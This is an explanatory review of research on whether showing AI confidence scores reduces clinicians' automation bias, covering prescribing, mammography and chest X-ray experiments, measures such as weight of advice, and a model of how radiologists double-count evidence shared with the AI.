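# Does showing an AI's confidence reduce clinicians' automation bias or only shift it?

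## What confidence scores are meant to do about automation bias

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient. It may suggest a diagnosis from an X-ray, warn that a drug is unsafe for someone with kidney disease, or estimate the risk of sepsis. When this software uses AI, it often displays a confidence score beside its advice. The score can be a number, a colour or a phrase, and it represents either how likely the output is to be right or how likely the patient is to have a disease. These two meanings are easy to confuse. A 3% probability of cancer, for example, may look like low confidence, but it amounts to 97% confidence that there is no cancer.

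Designers add confidence scores hoping that clinicians will follow sound advice and question weak advice. They want to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces the evidence for this bias to aviation and other monitoring work with older, non-AI systems, and finds that it persists with AI, including in medical diagnosis. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

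### Two kinds of error, and two kinds of misplaced reliance

Automation bias produces commission errors, in which a person acts on a system's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person misses something because the system did not flag it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, produced both in one experiment. They asked 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Every scenario included one drug that the patient should not have had. Sometimes the software raised an alert about that drug, sometimes it did no checking, and sometimes it missed that drug and raised an alert about a safe one.

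Without software checks, the students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios. When the software was running but gave no alert for that drug, they missed it in 77.8%, an increase known as the omission effect. They left out a safe drug in 7.4% of scenarios without software checks and in 64.3% when the software gave a false alert for it, which is the commission effect. When the software correctly flagged the dangerous drug, students missed it in only 8.3% of scenarios. Lyell and colleagues had told the students beforehand that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the built-in drug reference. That warning did not prevent the errors, and it did not indicate which alerts to doubt.

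Commission and omission describe how an error came about, which is separate from what happens to the patient. A false negative is a failure to diagnose or treat a condition that is present, and a false positive is a diagnosis or treatment of one that is absent. A radiologist who accepts a wrong suggestion of "benign" makes a commission error that results in a false negative.

Clinicians can also err by ignoring the AI. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that researchers generally use "over-reliance" to mean following wrong advice, "under-reliance" to mean rejecting right advice, and "appropriate reliance" to mean following right advice and overriding wrong advice. Suppose a radiologist reads a breast lump as benign. If that reading is correct but the radiologist changes it because the AI wrongly suggests cancer, that is over-reliance. If the lump is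 malignant and the AI says so, but the radiologist sticks to "benign", that is under-reliance, and the patient's cancer goes untreated.

Under-reliance on AI may well be more common than over-reliance. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) combined six simulations in which more than 300 medical professionals read knee scans, spinal X-rays, electrocardiograms and endoscopy images. The participants recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. They usually kept a correct diagnosis when the AI wrongly contradicted it. They also kept a mistaken diagnosis more often than they corrected it when the AI was right, although in the spinal X-ray study they corrected it more often. Pooled across the simulations, reliance was appropriate in just 28% of cases, partly because the formula counts a case where clinician and AI were both right only if the clinician's confidence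 rose afterwards. Still, a confidence score that made clinicians warier of all AI advice would worsen under-reliance, the more common fault in these simulations.

### How far wrong advice can pull a reading

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), studied over-reliance by having 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists assigned each image a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for breast findings, which guides the next step in care. The system's suggested category was always right for the first ten mammograms, to build the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

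| Experience | Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect was weaker in more experienced readers but still present. Inexperienced readers were also more likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, the kind of mistake that sends healthy women for further tests.

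The table compares right suggestions with wrong ones but doesn't show how the same radiologists performed alone, so the drop of 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers does not measure how much the AI harmed them. Some of the gap comes from the help that correct suggestions gave. The middle column also reflects some under-reliance, since readers given the right category chose a different one about a fifth of the time. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the system was simulated, that its error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of tools in clinical use, and that the readings had no real consequences. The experiment is therefore good evidence that radiologists are susceptible to bad advice, but not of how often they follow it in routine practice.

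Older reviews give smaller figures. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, pooled four studies published between 1995 and 2009, three on computer readings of electrocardiograms and one on computerised drug orders. Participants with faulty support made the corresponding error on 231 of 427 occasions, and participants without support on 172 of 407. Faulty support raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% (95% confidence interval 11% to 44%). Goddard also gathered four studies from 1999 to 2006 that recorded answers before and after people consulted a system. People changed a right answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of all cases. The denominator includes cases where the first answer was already wrong, so this range is not the share of correct judgments that wrong advice overturned, though people sometimes read it that way. In the study with the 6% figure, consulting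 the system also corrected wrong answers in 12% of cases, so the system helped on balance. All of these figures are dated because they describe text-based software from before modern machine learning, and the four before-and-after studies did not control for the effect.

### Why a score ought to help

People follow bad advice from automated systems partly because they overlook signs that it is bad, partly because they assume the system knows better than they do, and partly because they tend to take mental shortcuts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A clinician who checked every output from scratch would avoid most of these errors but lose the time the software was supposed to save. With a confidence score on each output, the clinician could take a quick look where the AI is nearly always right and do a full independent reading where it is often wrong.

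Early support for this came from a 2006 experiment included in Goddard's review, which covers aviation as well as medicine. Updating the confidence level with each piece of advice led to more appropriate reliance than showing one fixed level for the whole system. Showing confidence has since become a standard suggestion. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the Radiological Society of North America's press release on the mammogram experiment, lists showing the probability of each output among the possible safeguards. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (June 2026), clinicians using an AI diagnostic tool were right 62.5% of the time when it suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% of the time when it did not, and its developers are now adding certainty cues to the interface. However, Raees and Papangelis list showing AI uncertainty among the interventions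 that had no effect on appropriate reliance, though they cite a single study for it.

A confidence score can direct clinicians' attention well only if it matches how often the AI is right, a property called calibration. If a calibrated chest X-ray tool marks 100 images "pneumonia, 80%", about 80 of those patients should turn out to have pneumonia. But calibration is not enough. A tool that is right 86% of the time could print "86%" beside every output and be perfectly calibrated, yet clinicians would not learn which outputs to check. A useful score must also separate the outputs that are likely to be right from those that are likely to be wrong.

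Clinicians can't easily notice when this fails, because they see a model's output one patient at a time and nobody can judge calibration from one patient. Sánchez gives the example of a commercial sepsis model that ran in hundreds of American hospitals before anyone evaluated it independently. It missed two thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

### Four ways the errors could move

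If the score is well calibrated and clinicians pay attention to it, the total number of errors may fall. One type of error may also become less common while another becomes more common, and this could happen in four obvious ways.

Showing confidence scores could shift clinicians' errors towards cases where the AI is confident but wrong. A 95% confidence score beside a mistaken diagnosis reassures a clinician who might otherwise have looked again. If the score is reliable, these errors are rarer than low-confidence ones, but clinicians are also the least likely to catch them.

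Confidence scores could replace commission errors with omission errors. An AI that marks suspicious spots on a scan gives each spot a score but gives none to the rest of the image. A reader who spends time checking a doubtful mark has less time to examine the unmarked tissue. Omission errors can be serious even without scores. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers found a median of 71% of certain cancers unaided, but 39% when using an AI that had missed them.

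Clinicians could go from over-relying on the AI to under-relying on it if they treat a low score as a reason to discard its advice rather than check it. Uncertain predictions can also do harm themselves, and in at least one large experiment they made radiologists' readings worse.

Finally, the error could shift from the diagnosis to the treatment decision. A doctor who sees "pneumonia, 55%" may correctly diagnose pneumonia but hold off on antibiotics because the confidence score is low. Similarly, clinicians undertreated patients after an AI abstained under selective prediction, a design that withholds outputs likely to be wrong and notifies the clinician.

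### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how confidence scores can reduce automation bias overall while increasing it for high-confidence outputs. An AI produces 100 outputs. It marks 80 of them as 95% confident, and 4 of those are wrong. It marks the other 20 as 50% confident, and 10 of those are wrong, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. Without scores, clinicians accept 60% of the wrong outputs in both groups, meaning they end up with the same answer as the AI. With scores, they accept 90% of the wrong outputs marked 95% and 30% of those marked 50%.

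| Outputs | Wrong | Wrong and accepted, no scores | Wrong and accepted, with scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 marked 95% | 4 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 20 marked 50% | 10 | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| All 100 | 14 | 8.4 | 6.6 |

Accepted errors fall by about a fifth, from 8.4 to 6.6, but the high-confidence errors among them rise from 2.4 to 3.6, or from 29% to 55% of the total. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on which patients are in each row. If the AI tends to be confidently wrong about a rare and dangerous disease, patients with that disease are worse off with the scores than without them.

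The improvement also depends on calibration. If 10 of the same 14 errors had a confidence score of 95% and only 4 had a score of 50%, the same clinicians would accept 9 of the errors scored at 95% and 1.2 of those scored at 50%. The total of 10.2 is worse than the 8.4 they accepted without scores, even though the AI's accuracy is unchanged.

The sums so far count only wrong advice. Ten of the 20 outputs marked 50% were right, and clinicians who grow suspicious of that group will reject some of those too. If they cannot tell the right outputs from the wrong ones within the group, and their acceptance of the right ones also drops from 60% to 30%, they will reject 7 correct outputs instead of 4. In a yes-or-no diagnosis, rejecting a correct answer means giving a wrong one, so the 3 extra errors cancel the 3 that clinicians avoided in the same group by accepting fewer wrong outputs. Any overall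 gain would have to come from the 76 correct outputs marked 95%, which clinicians may now accept more readily.

A low confidence score helps only when the clinician who takes a second look is right more often than the AI on those cases, which tend to be hard. If the clinician is right no more than half the time, the warning just replaces false acceptances with false rejections.

### How researchers measure reliance

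The simplest measure is the share of wrong advice that people end up agreeing with, and it is misleading. Some of them would have made the same mistake alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the point in general form: when a person's first decision already matches the advice, nobody can infer reliance from the final one. Better experiments therefore record a decision before the advice and another after it, and look at the cases where the two parties disagreed. There are four outcomes to count:

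- The person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person held firm.
- The person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person gave way. This is over-reliance.
- The person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person changed their mind.
- The person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person held firm. This is under-reliance.

Goddard regarded correct judgments overturned by wrong advice as the clearest measure of automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured this in 28 trained pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In 7% of all AI-aided assessments, experts replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate. As with the older range of 6% to 11%, the denominator includes cases in which no such error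 was possible, because the AI was right or the expert had started out wrong. If a clinician started with the right answer in 100 cases, received wrong advice in 14 and gave way in 7, the rate would be 7% of all cases but 50% of those with wrong advice. The delay may also explain some of the changes, since some people will revise a difficult estimate after two weeks with no advice at all.

Where the judgment is a number, researchers can measure how far it moved. The usual index is the weight of advice:

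weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

Weight of advice is (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A pathologist who first estimates 20% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of advice of (30 − 20) / (40 − 20), or 0.5. A value of 0 means the advice had no effect, and 1 means the person adopted it fully. A negative value means the person moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means they moved past it. The index is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of general practitioners judging cancer risk with AI support in which the mean was about 0.54.

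Weight of advice measures how much advice influences doctors, which can be good or bad depending on the advice. A mean of 0.54 could come from doctors who adopt correct estimates and ignore wrong ones, or from doctors who move about halfway towards every estimate they see. Researchers have to calculate the index separately for right and wrong advice to detect appropriate reliance, and split it again by confidence score to detect an effect of the scores.

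Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to all of these measures in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, a position paper that criticises some of their own earlier studies as well as other people's. They argue that how clinicians rely on AI in a simplified task may not reflect how they rely on it in a clinic. Clinicians often accept only part of a recommendation, which an accept-or-reject count cannot record. The experiments usually present the AI as a second opinion on a finished case, whereas a hospital may use it as a bedside alert or show its output after the doctor has already placed the order. The AI's task is usually only a small part of the clinician's job. Clinicians also use the software in ways that accuracy scores don't measure, such as to explain a decision to a patient or colleague.

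The point about fragments is the strongest here. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis in a vignette has made an error, but on a ward the same suggestion might lead the doctor to order a test or an early follow-up visit, and the patient might end up better off. Sivaraman and colleagues want to keep reliance measures but build them into more realistic work. The objection applies more to some studies than to others. Assigning a BI-RADS category is close to what a radiologist does all day, and a wrong category directly affects what happens to the woman next. Choosing a diagnosis from a list, with no option to order a test or wait until morning, is much further from practice. Raees and Papangelis raise another problem, which is that 20 of the 22 studies in their review used lay people or crowd workers, so most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance does not come from clinicians.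 Even with expert participants, an experiment that stops at the diagnosis cannot detect an error that has moved to the treatment.

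## Radiologists shown an AI's disease probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was. For each patient, the radiologists gave their own probability of disease and, if they had not ruled the disease out, recommended for or against treatment or follow-up. The study first appeared as a working paper in 2023, and the current version is from August 2026.

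### How the experiment worked

The X-rays came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers published in 2019 after training it on 224,316 other chest X-rays. It used only the image and gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of a set of chest findings.

Agarwal and colleagues independently varied whether radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results). The history matters because X-rays are often ambiguous. For example, a cloudy patch in the lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia a more likely explanation. The AI had no access to the history, so radiologists who saw it had something to add.

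Combining the two gave four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with either one, and the X-ray with both. Radiologists went through these conditions under one of three arrangements.

| Radiologists | Patients each | Order of readings |
|---|---|---|
| 159 | 60 | 15 patients in each of the four conditions, no patient twice |
| 33 | 60 | Every patient in all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart |
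| 35 | 50 | Every patient first without the AI, then with it |

Showing each radiologist a patient only once rules out memory effects, but it doesn't allow a comparison of the same radiologist's readings of the same patient. Repeated sessions allow that comparison, but risk the radiologist remembering the AI's earlier figure. Agarwal and colleagues found that a probability shown in a previous session did not pull later readings towards it. Having radiologists always read without the AI first removes the risk, but any change in their readings might then come from taking a second look. The main results were similar in all three groups.

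The 159 and the 35 radiologists came from teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for American hospitals. The other 33 were staff of the Vinmec hospital group in Vietnam. Only about 14% of all participants worked in the United States, and about 60% had used AI tools for radiology before. Their accuracy was close to that of the Stanford radiologists who had originally read the same images. They had no explicit time limit and took 2.8 minutes per reading on average. Some could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy, but this did not significantly change how accurate they were.

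Most chest findings have no definitive test, and hospitals order further tests only for selected patients, so the researchers could not check the readings against the truth. Instead, five chest specialists at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, each with at least ten years' experience, gave a probability for every finding. A finding counted as present if their average was above 50%, so "accuracy" here means agreement with these experts. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something wrong with the heart or the space between the lungs).

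The AI's probabilities separated patients with these findings from patients without them fairly well. In a random pair of patients, one with a finding and one without, the AI gives the higher probability to the patient with the finding about 85% of the time. But the probabilities seem to have been too high. They averaged about 31%, while the experts judged the findings present in about 15% of cases. Part of that gap may come from rounding the experts' average to a yes or no at 50%, but a radiologist who took the AI's probabilities literally would probably have expected more disease than there was.

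### What the radiologists knew about the AI

Agarwal and colleagues prepared the participants more thoroughly than many hospitals would. Written instructions and a video explained how the AI worked, and a chart gave its accuracy on each finding. The instructions also cited earlier research in which the AI performed at or near the level of experts, and stated that it used only the X-ray and had no access to the clinical history.

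The radiologists then looked through 50 randomly chosen X-rays with the AI's probabilities beside them, to familiarize themselves with the tool. The instructions don't mention correct answers for these examples, so the radiologists could apparently judge the AI only against their own readings, which is a poor way to learn when the AI is right and they are wrong.

Finally, the radiologists had to answer eight true-or-false questions correctly before they could start. One was about whether the AI used the clinical history, and another was about whether a prediction of 80% means that the AI estimates that 80 out of 100 such cases have the disease. The poor results that followed are therefore hard to attribute to radiologists not knowing what a probability was. Not many of them distrusted the tool, either. In a survey at the end, 16% thought the AI was inaccurate and 13% thought it was unlikely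 to help in practice.

### Closer to the AI but no more accurate

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but that figure depends heavily on the standard used to judge accuracy. It fell to 61% when Agarwal and colleagues dropped the cases on which the five experts who set the standard had no clear view, and to 43% or 48% when they replaced the experts' readings with those of the other participants. The last two figures probably understate the AI's relative accuracy, because a standard based on participants' readings favours participants. Even so, the AI was at least about as good as a typical radiologist in the study, and optimally combining its output with a radiologist's reading would have been more accurate than using either alone.

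Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates closer to them but did not make the estimates more accurate. Without the AI, the radiologists' estimates differed from its probabilities by an average of 21 percentage points, and seeing the probabilities narrowed this gap by 18.3%. Accuracy was measured against the experts' yes or no, counted as 100% or 0%. Radiologists without the AI or the clinical history were off by an average of 22.6 points. The AI increased this error by 0.3 points, which is well within the margin of error, while clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points, or 4%. Radiologists also took about 4% longer with the AI.

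With other ways of setting the standard, the AI's average effect ranges from 0.6 points better to 1.9 points worse, with no large benefit in any version.

Radiologists' average accuracy stayed flat because two opposite effects cancelled out. When the AI gave a probability below 20%, a confident prediction that the disease was absent, radiologists who saw it became more accurate. When the probability was in the middle of the range, they became less accurate and made more incorrect follow-up recommendations. The AI rarely gave a probability above 80%, so the experiment provides little evidence about cases where it confidently predicted that a disease was present.

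The radiologists' estimates rose when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, although correct use of the same information would have lowered them on average. This harm from middling probabilities is a problem for the theory behind confidence scores, because uncertain predictions would have made little difference if the radiologists had given them little weight and relied on their own judgment. A disease probability is an awkward way to express doubt. A figure of 50% may mean that the AI's prediction is uncertain, but it also looks like a warning when only 15% of patients have the disease.

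AI assistance also helped radiologists who had been unsure of their own reading and harmed those who had been confident that the disease was absent. Some of that harm may be a statistical artefact, because Agarwal and colleagues used the radiologist's estimate without the AI both to sort the cases and as the baseline. A radiologist whose first estimate was unusually low would tend to give a higher one the second time, even without an AI. Since the disease is usually absent, the higher estimate would look like a loss of accuracy. Sorting the cases by the AI's probability avoids this problem, so the evidence that uncertain predictions do harm is stronger than the evidence about confident radiologists.

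### Confident and wrong

The benefit from confident predictions is also an average, and it includes some bad errors. Yu, Moehring and colleagues reanalysed the readings of 140 of the same radiologists on 15 findings in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024). They grouped the readings by how far the AI's probability was from the five experts' average.

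| AI's distance from the experts | Change in the radiologists' error when they saw the AI |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points lower |
| 20 to 40 points | 1.5 points higher |
| 40 to 60 points | 3.6 points higher |
| 60 to 80 points | 6.6 points higher |
| Over 80 points | 16.8 points higher |

In every case in the bottom row, the AI gave a very high probability to a disease that the experts had nearly ruled out. These high-confidence errors did far more damage per reading than any other kind, but they were rare. The bottom row contains 371 readings, compared with 176,130 in the top row, and the 95% confidence interval for the damage runs from 9.4 to 24.3 points. Confident predictions can therefore help on average while the few that are wrong mislead radiologists badly.

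Even when the AI's figure was more than 80 points from the experts', it moved radiologists' estimates by only 17 points. Yu and colleagues caution against inferring a psychological mechanism from this pattern, because the AI makes its large errors on particular kinds of case, which may also differ in other ways.

For errors of the same size, radiologists did better when the AI's probability was too low than when it was too high. They were more accurate with moderate underestimates than with no AI. This fits the signs that the AI's probabilities generally ran high, since an underestimate may have corrected radiologists who were overestimating.

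Yu and colleagues also estimated how the AI affected sensitivity, the share of patients with a finding whom a radiologist correctly identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the radiologist correctly clears. Averaged over the findings, the estimated change in sensitivity ranged across radiologists from a gain of 1.9 percentage points to a gain of 11.8, and the change in specificity ranged from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.1. The AI seems to have reduced false negatives fairly generally but increased false positives for some radiologists. Because most patients do not have any given disease, even a small loss of specificity can produce many false alarms.

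### A model of how the radiologists changed their minds

A person who combines information correctly should not, on average, do worse when given more of it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore concluded that the radiologists were making some mistake in combining the AI's reading with their own, and built a model to identify it.

The model uses odds instead of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25 and 50% to odds of 1. The natural logarithms of these odds, called log-odds, are −1.39 and 0. Log-odds are convenient because separate pieces of evidence simply add up. The equation is:

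ln(P / (1 − P)) = b × E + d × ln(Q / (1 − Q)) + error

- P is the probability that the radiologist reports after seeing the AI's prediction.
- Q is the probability that the same radiologist reports for the same patient without it.
- E is the strength of the AI's evidence. It is positive if the prediction makes disease more likely and negative if it makes disease less likely.
- b is the weight that the radiologist gives to the AI's evidence.
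- d is the weight that the radiologist gives to his or her own reading.
- The error term covers everything else that affects the estimate.

A radiologist who combines the two sources correctly has b and d both equal to 1. Agarwal and colleagues use the term automation neglect when b is smaller than d, which means the radiologist gives the AI's evidence too little weight relative to their own. If b is larger than d, they call it automation bias.

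The harder question is how to calculate E. The AI and the radiologist look at the same image, so much of what the AI detects is something the radiologist has already seen. The correct E counts only what the AI's prediction adds to the radiologist's own reading. A simpler and mistaken E ignores the overlap:

E = ln(A / (1 − A)) − ln(R / (1 − R))

Here A is the probability of disease given the AI's prediction alone, and R is the base rate, the share of patients who have the disease. Agarwal and colleagues call using this simpler version "signal dependence neglect". It is like hearing a rumour from two people who both got it from a third, and treating the second telling as confirmation.

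A radiologist whose only mistake is giving the AI too little weight adjusts their estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this cannot make decisions worse, as long as the radiologist gives full weight to their own reading, because any decision that changes is one that a perfect reasoner would also have changed. A radiologist who counts shared evidence twice can adjust too far, or even in the wrong direction, and may make worse decisions than with no AI.

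To see which mistakes the radiologists made, the researchers used 11,420 pairs of readings by the 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without the AI. They used other radiologists' readings of the same patients to correct for chance variation in each reading. They fitted the equation with three versions of E. One ignored the overlap, one allowed for the radiologist's reading of the finding in question, and one also allowed for the patient's other findings.

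The version that ignores the overlap fitted best, scoring 3 on a measure where lower is better, against 32 and 29 for the other two. It gave a weight of 0.26 to the AI and 0.88 to the radiologist's own reading. It was also the only version to reproduce the harm from middling probabilities. Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a disease was absent. This conflicts with another explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists fear missing something and so report the higher of their own probability and the AI's, because that rule could never lower an estimate.

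The low weight on the AI is less certain than the double counting. Radiologists' own probabilities do not match the experts' verdicts perfectly, and correcting for this nearly closes the gap, with estimated weights of 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. The version of the model that ignores overlap still fits better than the other two after the correction, although all three fit much worse than before.

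### A worked case

Suppose 20% of patients have a certain disease, and a radiologist looks at one patient's X-ray and also puts that patient's probability at 20%. The AI then gives 50%. For simplicity, assume that half of all patients with that AI score have the disease.

The radiologist's own log-odds are −1.39. If the radiologist ignores the overlap, the AI's evidence is 0 − (−1.39), or 1.39. With the fitted weights, the new log-odds are 0.26 × 1.39 + 0.88 × (−1.39), or −0.86, which is a probability of about 30%.

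With the same weights, the radiologist can rely on the AI too little or too much, depending on what the AI detected. If its evidence were completely separate from the radiologist's, the correct answer would be 50%, and 30% would be too low. If the AI were instead responding to a faint shadow that the radiologist had already examined and judged harmless, it would have added nothing. The correct answer would still be 20%, and 30% would be too high.

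So teaching radiologists to trust the AI more could backfire. A radiologist who gave both sources full weight but still ignored their overlap would reach an estimate of 50%. When the AI has added no new information, giving its evidence a low weight limits the error from counting that evidence twice.

Estimates can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees strong signs of disease and starts at 60%, while the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is above the base rate of 20%, a radiologist who ignores the overlap treats it as further evidence of disease, and under the fitted weights the estimate rises to about 62%. One who accounted for the overlap might well lower the estimate in response to the AI's figure.

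Small changes like these can alter treatment. Agarwal and colleagues inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that the typical participant regarded a false positive as about half as bad as a false negative, which implies recommending follow-up when the probability of disease is above one third. If the radiologist in the first example had started at 25% instead of 20%, the AI's 50% would have raised the estimate to about 35%, just above the threshold for follow-up. If the AI had added no new information, the patient would have further tests because the radiologist had counted the same shadow twice.

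Agarwal and colleagues used the model to sort the actual readings into three groups, and the observed effects of the AI largely matched the model's predictions.

| What the model predicts if radiologists ignore the overlap | Share of readings | Observed change in error with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| They move in the right direction and not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| They move in the right direction but may overshoot | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
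| They move in the wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

The average barely changed because smaller losses in three quarters of the readings almost exactly offset the large improvement in the other quarter. According to the model, someone who combined the information correctly would have improved in all three groups.

In theory, the same problem can arise outside this experiment. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model people who treat AI advice as independent even though they and the AI share some evidence. In their analysis, whether the advice helps or impairs people depends on how much evidence they share with the AI and on the AI's ability.

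### Why most cases would go to the AI or the radiologist alone

If radiologists are bad at combining their own reading with the AI's, it may be better not to ask them to. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best way to divide cases between the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's probabilities. Their rule uses only the AI's probability, because that is available before anyone has spent time on the case. For each probability, they chose the option with the lowest total of the expected cost of errors and the cost of the radiologist's time. They valued that time at $10 per patient and treated the AI as free.

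When the AI is confident that a disease is absent, showing its prediction makes the radiologist more accurate, but the AI alone is still more accurate than the assisted radiologist and costs nothing. When the AI is uncertain, the radiologist is more accurate than the AI, and showing the prediction makes the radiologist less accurate.

The exact division of cases between the AI and radiologists depends on how much a missed diagnosis costs. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, most of them without the AI. An unaided radiologist makes errors equivalent to about 12.4 missed diagnoses per 100 cases. The most accurate division of cases reduces these errors and saves about $4.90 of radiologist time per case.

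If radiologists combined the information correctly, the results would be very different, and most of the costly decisions should go to a radiologist who sees the AI's predictions. Even if a missed diagnosis cost $10,000, the AI could still decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would never overrule it in those cases.

The estimated savings are probably too high. Agarwal and colleagues consider one finding at a time, which they note suits cases where the referring doctor is looking for a particular problem. Usually, a radiologist who leaves airspace opacity to the AI still has to open the image and look for fractures, tumours and other problems. The AI saves the $10 only if it can take over the whole X-ray. The calculation also leaves out who would be responsible for an AI's mistake when no doctor had looked at the image.

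Hiding the AI's uncertain predictions from radiologists resembles selective prediction, but the argument for it here is that even an informative prediction can do harm if the radiologist counts its evidence twice. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported that Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author of the experiment, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for clearly separating the roles of AI and radiologists.

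Some of the same researchers reached a different conclusion about uncertain cases in a later experiment with people checking facts online, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction, although showing the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. The participants were not clinicians and the task did not involve images, so the result does not overturn the radiology findings, but it suggests that hiding uncertain predictions is not always best.

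### Which radiologists gained

About 48% of the radiologists improved on the two main findings when they had the AI. Yu and colleagues looked for ways to identify them, so that a hospital could give the AI only to those who would benefit, but found no reliable one. Years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit, separately or together.

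Skill did not predict how much radiologists improved with the AI either. Those who made more errors without the AI appeared to improve more with it, but anyone who has bad luck on one set of readings will tend to do better on the next, with or without an AI. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on one set of patients and improvement on another, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. The same effect could affect any study that claims AI helps weaker clinicians most.

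Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a weak sign that self-knowledge matters. Martin compared the average confidence of each of the 227 radiologists when working without the AI with how often that radiologist was right. The gap between the two measures the calibration of the radiologist, not of the AI. For example, a radiologist who is right 90% of the time but 97% confident on average has a gap of 7 points. To avoid the problem that Yu and colleagues identified, Martin measured these traits on patients other than the one whose unaided reading served as the baseline.

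Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with smaller gaps gained more from the AI. A gap one standard deviation smaller was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points in accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.93). For comparison, average accuracy over all 15 findings rose from 90.1% without the AI to 90.6% with it. Both averages are high because most findings are absent in most patients.

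The result is plausible, because radiologists who overrate their own readings have less reason to listen to advice. Overconfidence in their own judgment was also the main reason people in the fact-checking experiment underused the AI. But Martin's evidence is fragile. The relationship appears only after adjusting for accuracy, and it loses statistical significance in several checks, including two with other measures of calibration. Martin did not register the analysis in advance and co-wrote the earlier study that proposed the idea. The data do not show that training radiologists to judge their own accuracy better would improve their use of AI.

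### How far the results reach

The experiment only compared radiologists working without AI to radiologists who saw an AI's predictions as probabilities, so it cannot measure the effect of showing probabilities instead of labels alone. A label such as "airspace opacity present" might have misled radiologists more than a probability did, or less. Measuring that difference would require a third group that saw the same predictions as yes-or-no answers. The experiment does show that displaying a probability is not enough to make radiologists discount uncertain advice.

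Agarwal and colleagues define automation bias by the relative weights that radiologists give to the AI and to their own reading, and by that definition the average radiologist showed the opposite, automation neglect. But the term usually refers to errors that follow wrong advice, and the radiologists made many of those. Someone who gives an AI only a quarter of the weight it deserves will still be misled when it is badly wrong. Automation neglect therefore does not contradict the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which far fewer readings were correct when the AI's suggestion was wrong. It also fits well with the under-reliance that Cabitza and colleagues found in other kinds of medical imaging.

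CheXpert dates from 2019, and a newer model might be more accurate and have better-calibrated probabilities. Fewer of its predictions would then be uncertain or badly wrong, which could turn the average effect positive. Greater accuracy would not by itself stop radiologists from counting the same evidence twice, and an AI that used the clinical history as well as the image would rely on even more of the evidence they already use. The AI also did not mark where on the image it had found a problem. Yu and colleagues suggest that such explanations might help radiologists recognise bad predictions, although they would also give radiologists more to take in.

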